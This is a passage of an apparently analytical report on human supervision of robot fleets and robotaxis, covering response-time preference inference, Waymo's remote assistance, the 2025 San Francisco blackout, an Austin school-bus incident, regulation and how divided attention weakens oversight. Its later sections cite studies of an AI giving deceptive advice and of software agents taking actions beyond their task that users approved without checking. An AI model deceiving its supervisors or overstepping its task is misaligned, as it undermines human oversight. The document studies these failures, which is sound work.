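The time a person takes to answer a preference query can show how strongly she prefers one option to the other. Most work on this uses the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the model's two main quantities, the drift and the barrier. The drift is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and it is larger when one option is much better than the other. The barrier is how much evidence the person needs before she decides. A strong preference makes answers faster and more consistent, while a higher barrier makes them more consistent but slower.

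With drift *v* and barriers at *a* and −*a*, and with the noise scaled to 1,

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*av*)),

average decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*).

If *a* is 1 and *v* is half the difference in reward, the first formula is the choice probability that robot 5 used. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also notes that the model reduces to the usual one without response times.

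Suppose one unit of time is 10 seconds. At robot 5's fork, a person who puts speed first takes 9 seconds to decide on average, and one who wants to keep clear of children takes 6, because her preference is stronger. If the supervisor chooses the longer route after *t* seconds, robot 5 multiplies the odds that she puts speed first, which start at 60 to 40, by *e*^(*t*/10 − 2). A 3-second decision lowers the probability that she puts speed first to 22%, below the 30% that robot 5 got from the choice alone. A 20-second decision leaves it at 60%, because the hesitation cancels out the evidence from the choice.

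Response times could be especially helpful when answers come from several people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average preference of a group whose members disagree, which is difficult to do from their pooled choices alone. Supervisors who share a fleet in shifts are such a group, although their average preference may not suit any of them.

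The experimental evidence is less encouraging for response times recorded during ordinary work. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each person's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the model to expect larger reward differences for the faster ones. It uses only this order, so it doesn't have to assume an exact relation between time and preference. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard method to reach the same accuracy.

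Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on 227 real crowdworkers' comparisons of AI-written text, where response times did not help. Agreement between workers was a much better sign of a strong preference, and using it raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. They suspect that the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices. They did not test this explanation, but it would apply even more to a supervisor doing several jobs at once.

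#### Why the robot needs to know when she started reading

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that ordinary time stamps can supply response times even for experiments that weren't designed to study them. In a fleet, though, the time stamps may only record when a robot sent its question and when the answer came back, and most of the time in between may have nothing to do with the decision.

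Suppose the supervisor does not notice the robot's question for 20 seconds, then chooses the longer route after 3 seconds of thought. A robot that treats all 23 seconds as decision time estimates a 67% probability that she puts speed first, instead of 22%. If the question had waited 2 minutes in the queue, the estimate would exceed 99.9%, even though she quickly chose the longer route.

Ranking answers within each person, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, corrects for someone who is always slow, but not for waits that change from one question to the next. Subtracting the average wait doesn't help much either, because individual waits vary by minutes and the useful differences are a few seconds.

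The interface should therefore record when the supervisor opens a question as well as when she answers it. Even then, some of the time between the two goes into finding out where the robot is, and she may break off to help another robot. A busy supervisor may also decide on less evidence, so a quick answer during a rush is a weaker sign of a strong preference than an equally quick one on a quiet shift.

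If a robot can't tell when the supervisor started reading, it should use only her choice. *ResponseRank* can handle this case because a comparison without a usable response time can form its own group, where the method is identical to the standard one.

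## Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies already use supervision by request for thousands of cars on public roads. The supervisors, whom Waymo calls remote assistance agents, often work hundreds or thousands of miles from the cars. Outsiders know about their work mainly from the companies' statements and from official inquiries into things that went wrong.

### How a car asks, and who decides

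When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, the car sends a question to a human agent. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras next to a 3D picture of what the software has detected. She can also rewind the video to see what led up to the question. She then answers the question, marks a lane as closed, or asks the car to use a particular lane. In the most complicated situations, she can propose a path.

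According to Waymo, the car's software evaluates the remote assistant's input and stays in control of the driving. The car may still stop if the software determines that stopping is safest, and roadside staff have to fetch it if it can't start again by itself.

Some agents respond to collisions as well as answering questions. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, as Land Line reported in *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo also has an Event Response Team, which deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

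*Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, separates assisting from driving much as Shi and colleagues do. It counts anyone who does some of the driving in real time as a remote driver. Waymo's agents would be remote assistants under the draft, if their work is as Waymo describes it.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. These are the company's own figures, and they work out to about 43 cars per agent.

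The ratio of 43 cars per agent doesn't measure workload, so it can't be compared directly with the queue calculation, in which one supervisor was already struggling with ten delivery robots. An agent has almost nothing to do if each of her 43 cars asks one short question a day, but if each asks every ten minutes, she gets more than four questions a minute and can't keep up. The 3,000 cars also include any that are charging or under repair, and the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on a single crash.

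Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 an hour for each agent on duty if the rides are spread evenly over the week. If each ride led to one question and each answer took a minute, agents would be busy 57% of the time. With one question every ten rides they would be busy 6% of the time, and with two per ride questions would arrive faster than agents could answer them. Waymo has not published how many questions there are or how long they take, so these figures don't show how busy agents actually are.

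Waymo claimed in 2024 that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of such situations without assistance. If so, agents answer far fewer questions than the cars send. But Waymo gave no figure and did not repeat the claim in the February 2026 post. A question that a car withdraws can still take up an agent's time if she has already started to look at it.

A large group of agents can start on a question sooner than a lone supervisor who is equally busy, because someone in the group is nearly always just finishing. Suppose that all 70 agents share one queue, that any of them can answer any question, and that each answer takes a minute on average. Even if the agents were busy 90% of the time, a question would wait only about 2.5 seconds. With a single supervisor who was equally busy and had a very large fleet, it would wait 9 minutes. This advantage depends on the cars asking independently of one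 another.

### What the other companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their agents help a car, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy the agents are.

Most of them did give figures for network latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent:

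| Company | Typical latency, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

A dash means that Markey's office reported no figure. Waymo's numbers are medians, so half of its signals take longer.

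Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and it keeps moving until the remote driver's reaction reaches it. Knowing Tesla's latency would therefore be especially useful.

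Latency matters much less when an agent only answers questions. An agent abroad adds 0.2 seconds to the round trip compared with one in the United States. In Nehme's experiment, people needed about 25 seconds to find an object in a vehicle's camera picture, so the time an agent spends looking and thinking is probably much longer than the added delay. Markey's office found no research or federal standard on what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. Its stronger point is that connections sometimes fail or slow down badly, which median latency doesn't reflect. Several companies said that if their cars can't reach an agent in time, the cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. They typically do this by pulling over.

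Waymo is also the only one of the seven with agents overseas. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, about half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. A faster connection won't help an agent who doesn't know the traffic rules where the car is driving, so training probably deserves more attention than the extra 100 milliseconds of delay.

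### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and then they wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of the outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo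 suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

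Other accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, gives a figure of about 1,500. That is nearly twice the number of robotaxis in the area, because each car stopped about twice on average.

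The count may also overstate how often the cars had trouble at dark traffic lights. Waymo points out that it can include stops behind other vehicles or in ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage happened at a different dark signal, the cars made about 5,400 crossings without a stoppage.

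#### What the numbers leave out

Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or the response times. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted before anyone took corrective action, but Waymo's answer included no durations, so the length of a typical wait is unknown.

At a conference with the commission on 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. It released the count three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, its representatives still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for the cars in operation. Waymo had published its worldwide staffing figures two weeks earlier, but these don't show how many agents were working on the evening of the blackout.

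According to the city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's percentages. First responders moved at least two of the cars.

Emergency crews had trouble reaching Waymo too. The SFCTA describes one response that took almost an hour, and Cortese's office mentions reported delays of up to 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline for first responders.

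### Why staffing for the average failed

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many requests its agents normally handle, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how a blackout can overwhelm a well-staffed service. Suppose 70 agents each answer one request a minute, and the fleet sends an average of 35. If the requests are independent, more than 70 will arrive in the same minute only about once in 30 years. A manager could reasonably conclude from these figures that the service had twice the staff it needed.

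Now a blackout affects 800 of the cars, and each of them needs a confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. While they are all moving, they send 80 requests a minute. The rest of the fleet still sends 35, so the agents receive 115 requests a minute but can answer only 70.

The backlog grows until so many cars are standing still that new requests arrive no faster than the agents can handle them. At that point the response time is about 13 minutes, and around 450 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment. Cars in other cities that share the queue wait just as long, even though their traffic lights are working.

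To keep up, the company would need about 110 agents instead of 70. But a six-hour blackout like this would raise the year's average number of requests by less than 0.2%, so a staffing plan based on that average would hardly change. A company can prepare for such an event only by working out what could make many cars need help at once, which it can't learn from past averages.

A real blackout could be worse than this, because a car that gets its confirmation may meet another dark signal a few streets later and have to ask again. Stopped cars also block each other. A few days after the San Francisco jams, Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures showed some robotaxis blocking others. If four cars are stuck in a line, answering the last one first doesn't help, because it can't move until the others do. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests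 could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of agents alone would cause. He had seen such weaknesses elsewhere in the industry, but had no evidence about Waymo's system.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo traced the problem to its confirmation requests, an early precaution introduced when its fleet was small, which had worked during smaller outages. It has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars have this information when they reach a dark signal. The company's director of product management said that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

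When hundreds of cars would send the same request, removing the need for it is more promising than answering faster. One person can establish that the power is out and tell the whole fleet. The drawback is that cars then cross junctions where the signals are out without a remote agent's check. Waymo has published no comparison of how often cars and agents misjudge such crossings, so the effect on safety is uncertain.

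Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December, the service was suspended almost an hour after requests surged. An earlier warning would let the company take cars off the road while most of them are still moving. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

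These measures best prepare Waymo for another power cut. Smith mentions a harder case, in which the outage also takes down the wireless network. The cars then couldn't get help, and Waymo couldn't tell them about the blackout. Floods, earthquakes and large crowds could also confuse many cars at once, and the cars might need help with a different question in each case.

Where a car waits also matters, because a car stopped at a junction can block an ambulance. Smith wants to add a minimum requirement to the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition. Companies describe their robotaxis as "level 4", meaning they can stop safely without human help. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, where the system may rely on a person to take over.

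### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructs what happened from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

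The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody crashed.

The car had correctly decided to stay where it was, and it broke the law because it asked a question and followed the answer. In the example with the cones, asking helped because the supervisor was wrong much less often than the robot.

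Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when the advice contradicts something it has clearly detected, such as a parked lorry on the path an agent proposes. But if a car requests help with whether a bus has its signals on, it has presumably not been able to tell from its own sensors, so it has little to check the answer against. Asking a second agent before the car passes a possible school bus would be a better check, though it would double the work.

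The form of the question may also have been unhelpful, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. With separate questions, a wrong answer to one might have been easier to notice. There is no evidence yet that the form of the question caused the mistake.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences abroad doesn't explain the error. The NTSB's preliminary account does not attribute the agent's answer to latency, workload, poor training or any other cause. The investigation opened in January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, or until early 2027.

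The incident was part of a longer series. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 for a software fix, which it said it had completed in November. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

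The defect concerns cars that slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, as the car in Austin did. But the published findings don't show how many of the other cars had asked an agent first. If most had not, better remote assistance would fix only a small part of the problem.

### Rules for remote assistance

When Senator Markey's office published its findings, no federal standards governed how companies ran remote assistance. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill on how driverless vehicles should behave around emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

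California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, summarized in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars or shorter hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. According to Digital Policy Alert, provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July, including a duty to maintain a dedicated line for emergency services.

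Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization". They must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck at the same time, which could reveal a common cause.

However, the definition covers only a car that is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for an agent's answer and then drives on doesn't appear to count. Of the 1,593 stoppages in the blackout, more than 1,500 ended with the car driving on by itself, so the new reports would probably have left them out. The Public Utilities Commission's two-minute definition covers them, but Waymo normally claims that the figures reported under it are confidential.

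A second California measure, Senate Bill 1246, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* lists its main requirements. Companies must send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, notify cities when an outage affects their vehicles, and report response times to the state every quarter. They face fines of up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. Remote drivers must work in the United States and hold an American licence.

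Legislators weakened the bill's provisions on remote assistance. In June, the Office of Senator Dave Cortese described a version that set standards for remote staffing and applied the location and licence rules to remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The summaries of the final bill mention only remote drivers. If the law uses that term as the DMV does, Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines. Companies must report response times for incidents involving their vehicles, but these may reveal little about how long a car waits for an answer to an ordinary question.

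An early version of the bill also required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. For Waymo's 3,000 cars, that would have meant 1,000 agents on duty instead of about 70. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio is unrelated to the number of requests per hour, trip or mile. The foundation campaigns against regulation of this kind, but it is right that a ratio is a poor measure of workload. A better rule would need data on request rates, which the companies refuse to publish.

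A revised District of Columbia bill from November 2026 would let the city's regulator set the number of remote operators per vehicle, limit operators' working hours and require them to hold a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). It would also cap each company at 200 vehicles, which would limit how many of a company's cars a single blackout could strand, whatever the staffing ratio. The bill was awaiting a committee vote in mid-November, and robotaxis could start operating in the city by 2028 if it passes, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

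A regulator could instead set a maximum response time and let companies decide on staffing. Waymo opposed a similar standard for how quickly staff must answer passengers, arguing that staffing and response times will change as fleets grow and cars handle more situations without help. This is a good reason not to fix the number of agents, but a weaker reason not to limit response times, since a company whose cars need less help could meet the limit more easily. The limit would also have to apply during emergencies, because a company could meet a yearly average and still leave hundreds of cars waiting when traffic lights fail.

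## How divided attention changes the quality of oversight

A maximum response time would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. Slow answers are only one of four ways oversight can fail. A robot may fail to ask about a decision that a person should have made. If it does ask, the answer may come too late or be wrong, or the supervisor may approve the robot's proposal without checking it. Approval without checking is the hardest to find afterwards, because the record shows a prompt answer and usually nothing went wrong.

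### The robot never asks

When a robot doesn't report a problem, the supervisor has to notice it herself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this with a single robot. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at an Australian research agency and a university. They watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems without asking for help. Participants could intervene once per tunnel system by placing a waypoint, which ended the run. Until then, everyone saw the same recording. The researchers later simulated how the robot would have continued with and without each intervention.

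In three of the tunnel systems, the robot eventually got stuck. In the fourth, it kept moving, but near the end of the run it went back through a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot also covered more ground in that system when left alone than after people stepped in.

The design partly explains this result, because anyone who had already stepped in never saw the mistake. But participants had only one robot to watch and nothing else to do, so a supervisor with ten robots would probably miss more mistakes.

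A stationary vehicle is easier to notice. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched videos from three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles for 15 minutes each and decided which ones needed a remote driver. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call a driver, whether or not it needed one (correlation 0.83). The vehicle's own message had the strongest effect. Participants called a driver 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't.

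The 94% includes many vehicles that needed no help, so it doesn't show how many problems people missed. It does suggest that people mostly accept a vehicle's self-assessment. If a vehicle wrongly reports that all is well, a supervisor will probably believe it.

People also become less watchful over time. *Underload on the Road* summarizes research that began with radar operators in the 1940s. When people watch for rare signals, their performance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the signals are rare, as on a quiet shift with reliable robots.

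Reliable automation can make people less watchful too. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, published in 1993, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and had to catch any malfunction that the monitoring software missed. They did substantially worse at catching malfunctions when the software's reliability stayed constant than when it switched between low and high every ten minutes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who worked without it.

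A fleet operator who improves the robots should therefore expect supervisors to catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. The improvement may still be worthwhile. If robots make 20 mistakes a month instead of 100, and supervisors catch 30% of them instead of 60%, the number they miss falls from 40 to 14.

Supervisors also know less about each robot when they have more robots to watch. In the *FleetScape* study, six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. The average score on drone status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Scores on overall mission progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.70. One pilot said that with few drones he could improve the plan, but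 with many he concentrated on keeping everyone safe.

Six people are too few for precise estimates, and remembering the state of fifteen drones is harder than remembering the state of five, even with full attention. The pattern still matters for oversight because a supervisor may know roughly how the whole job is going but lose track of the one robot doing something wrong.

### The answer comes too late

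Distraction can delay an answer even when the queue is empty. According to Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), remote drivers distracted by reading reacted an average of 5.3 seconds later. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 70 metres. The same delay hardly matters for a delivery robot that has already stopped at the cones.

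People also respond more slowly to problems that automation normally handles for them. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had people direct simulated air traffic with software that helped prevent conflicts between aircraft. When the software missed a conflict, people who had been relying on a higher degree of automation took longer to resolve it.

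Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that participants took 13 seconds on average to respond in the experiment with three to nine vehicles. They only had to decide whether a vehicle needed help, which a separate remote driver would have provided. A supervisor who also solves the problems would be slower.

A faster response isn't always better. In the tunnel experiment, novices intervened significantly earlier than experienced participants, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced participants often waited to see whether the robot would free itself, and their interventions led to more explored ground. If a regulator set a maximum response time without also checking the answers, operators might meet it by having supervisors answer before understanding the problem.

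### The answer is wrong

After novices stepped in, the robot covered no more ground on average than it would have alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both the intermediate and experienced groups did significantly better than the robot alone. Nearly everyone placed waypoints close to the robot, but novices and intermediates often pointed it in the wrong direction. In one system, they sent it into a narrow tunnel where it had trouble.

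Novices didn't seem to know that their help was poor. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experienced participants' 6.8, while intermediates gave 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question, but their ratings suggest that asking supervisors how sure they are won't reveal whose answers need checking.

The experienced group had only five members. Jiang and colleagues also appear to have treated each person's four interventions as independent when they tested for differences between groups, which makes those differences look more certain than they are. The direction of the differences is still plausible, and it matters for the ask-or-act rule because asking a supervisor who is as likely to be wrong as the robot has no benefit, even if she answers at once.

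These mistakes came from inexperience, since everyone could give the robot their full attention. The experiment with several vehicles comes closer to showing what divided attention does. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports that participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles. With three, they often called for a driver when none was needed. This is better evidence that too little work can cause mistakes than the earlier response-time experiments provided, although Coventry University attributes the needless calls to over-alertness rather than boredom.

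The results for nine vehicles are unclear. The paper's abstract describes temporary surges to nine as manageable without a significant loss of performance, but the university's announcement says that performance dropped considerably. The abstract alone is not enough reason for an operator to plan for nine.

### The supervisor approves without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. In monitoring tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to overlook problems that the system doesn't flag and to follow incorrect advice.

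A supervisor who follows bad advice may have misjudged it, or she may never have checked it. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) describes a virtual-reality task with a team of drones in which an AI sometimes gave deceptive advice. Participants who resisted the advice showed a strong brain signal over the front of the head around when they pressed the button, and those who followed it showed a much weaker one. The researchers concluded that those who followed the advice had not started checking it. The brain signal is indirect evidence of that, but if they are right, showing a supervisor more information won't help unless something also makes her check the advice.

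It is less clear how often professional supervisors would do this. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks like their own work. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find a bias, it was much weaker.

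The evidence on whether people check automation less under time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests, though its experiment did not test this, that busy people may stop keeping track of how reliable a system is and go on using their earlier judgement. If a software update made the delivery robots worse at recognizing building sites, a supervisor with a full queue might keep approving their proposals for longer than one with time to spare.

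Problems with user approval of software agents' actions give some idea of how this can develop. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with such agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agents' actions had been approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. A robot that treats every approval as evidence of what its supervisor wants would then learn a preference she doesn't have.

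### Whether pricing the delay weakens oversight

Under the ask-or-act rule, a busy supervisor sees a smaller share of the robots' decisions, often just when many robots are in difficulty. This seems to be a serious objection to penalizing delay.

A version of the delivery fleet shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each robot faces a decision after every 9 minutes of work on average, and the value of asking, measured in minutes of robot time, is spread evenly between 0 and 10. A robot asks only if this value exceeds the expected response time. Otherwise it decides for itself and drives on at once.

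If fifteen robots asked about everything, the response time would be 6.3 minutes, and only 37% of questions would be worth sending. But if the robots sent only 37%, each would work for an average of 24 minutes between questions, and the queue calculation gives a response time of 2.0 minutes. At that response time, 80% of questions would be worth sending, and sending them would lengthen the queue again.

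The fleet settles where the two conditions agree. If *a* is the share of questions that robots send and *R* is the response time in minutes, then *a* = 1 − *R*/10, and *R* must also be the response time of a fleet whose robots work for 9/*a* minutes between questions. With fifteen robots, this gives *a* = 64% and *R* = 3.6 minutes. The same calculation for other fleets gives:

| Robots | Response time (minutes) | Share of questions sent | Decisions per hour without asking |
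|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 86% | 4 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 76% | 13 |
| 15 | 3.6 | 64% | 29 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 52% | 50 |

The drop is therefore much smaller than the first estimate of 37% suggests, but still considerable, and it gets worse when decisions surge. If something unusual made each of the fifteen robots face a decision every 3 minutes instead of every 9, the response time would rise to 6.5 minutes. The robots would send only 35% of their questions and make about 112 decisions an hour without asking.

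In defence of the rule, robots hold back only the least valuable questions. With fifteen robots in normal conditions, no unsent question is worth more than 3.6 minutes, and the average is 1.8. Under the rule, asking gains the robots an average of 2.1 minutes per decision after subtracting the wait. If they asked about everything, they would lose 1.3 minutes per decision, because the average question would be worth 5 minutes and take 6.3 to answer.

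This defence works only if the robots can tell which questions are valuable. Suppose one overconfident robot estimates every question at half its true value. In a fleet of five, it would make about 29% of its decisions without asking, instead of 14%. In a fleet of fifteen, it would make about 72% without asking, instead of 36%, including some where an answer would have saved 7 minutes. The robot is equally overconfident in both fleets, but the longer queue makes the consequences worse. An operator who has robots weigh delay before asking therefore needs some way to find out what happens when they don't ask.

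### Whether fewer questions get better answers

A supervisor who receives fewer questions may also answer them better. Suppose the fifteen robots make 36% of decisions themselves and get 10% of those wrong, while the supervisor gets 2% of the rest wrong. Then 0.36 × 10% + 0.64 × 2%, or about 4.9%, of all decisions are wrong. If the robots asked her about every decision and her error rate stayed at 2%, there would be fewer mistakes but much longer waits. But if the extra load pushed her error rate above 4.9%, there would be more mistakes as well as longer waits.

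It isn't known how much a heavier load raises a supervisor's error rate. The experiments with uncrewed vehicles showed slower responses at very high utilisation, but slower responses aren't necessarily less accurate. A larger share of the learned alerts for the four-legged robot were useful, perhaps only because they came at better moments, not because people answered better.

An experiment with software agents gives a less encouraging result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants approved or rejected the agent's actions as they came up, while others first wrote rules that settled some of the requests in advance. When a prompt concerned an action that went beyond the agent's task, the first group approved it 40.3% of the time and the group with rules 66.8%. In the initial sample of 94 people, the share of this overreach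 that was blocked overall was also 25 percentage points lower in the group with rules.

That is a reason not to assume that asking fewer questions will improve the answers, but it does not prove that fewer prompts made people careless. The second group saw only the actions that their own rules had not settled, so the two groups' prompts aren't fully comparable. The rules also came from the users, whereas a robot would select questions by their estimated value.

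The type of question a robot stops asking may matter more than the number it stops asking. If robot 2 asks for confirmation when its proposal is wrong only once in a hundred times, the supervisor will approve 99 proposals for every one she should reject, and people doing this kind of task stop noticing rare signals. If it asks only when it has a 30% chance of being wrong, she regularly sees why checking is necessary. This fits the research on vigilance and constant reliability, but none of these experiments varied how selective the robots were and measured how accurately supervisors answered.

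### What the remedies cost in attention

The most direct remedy is to require a person to decide certain cases, however long the queue is. The drawbacks are modest if there are few such cases. If one in ten decisions in the fleet of fifteen must always go to the supervisor, the response time rises by about ten seconds, and the robots send 63% of their other questions instead of 64%. This assumes that the required decisions are as valuable on average as the others.

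It is difficult to choose which actions should require a person's decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The system then always forbids some actions, always allows harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person. For the delivery fleet, entering a site where people are working would require a person's decision, but choosing between two empty pavements would not. The list of required decisions must also be short enough for supervisors to handle during a surge, since the confirmations that overwhelmed Waymo's agents in the blackout had begun as a precaution of this kind.

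People may approve a robot's plan without checking it, even when their approval is required. In a pilot study for *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, people told several robot arms what to do, and software turned each instruction into a list of actions. A participant had to approve each of the 14 plans before it could run. Participants reported a low workload, and the average time from instruction to action was 198 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for a manual reference. But the study was small, and a low reported workload doesn't show whether participants would have caught a bad plan.

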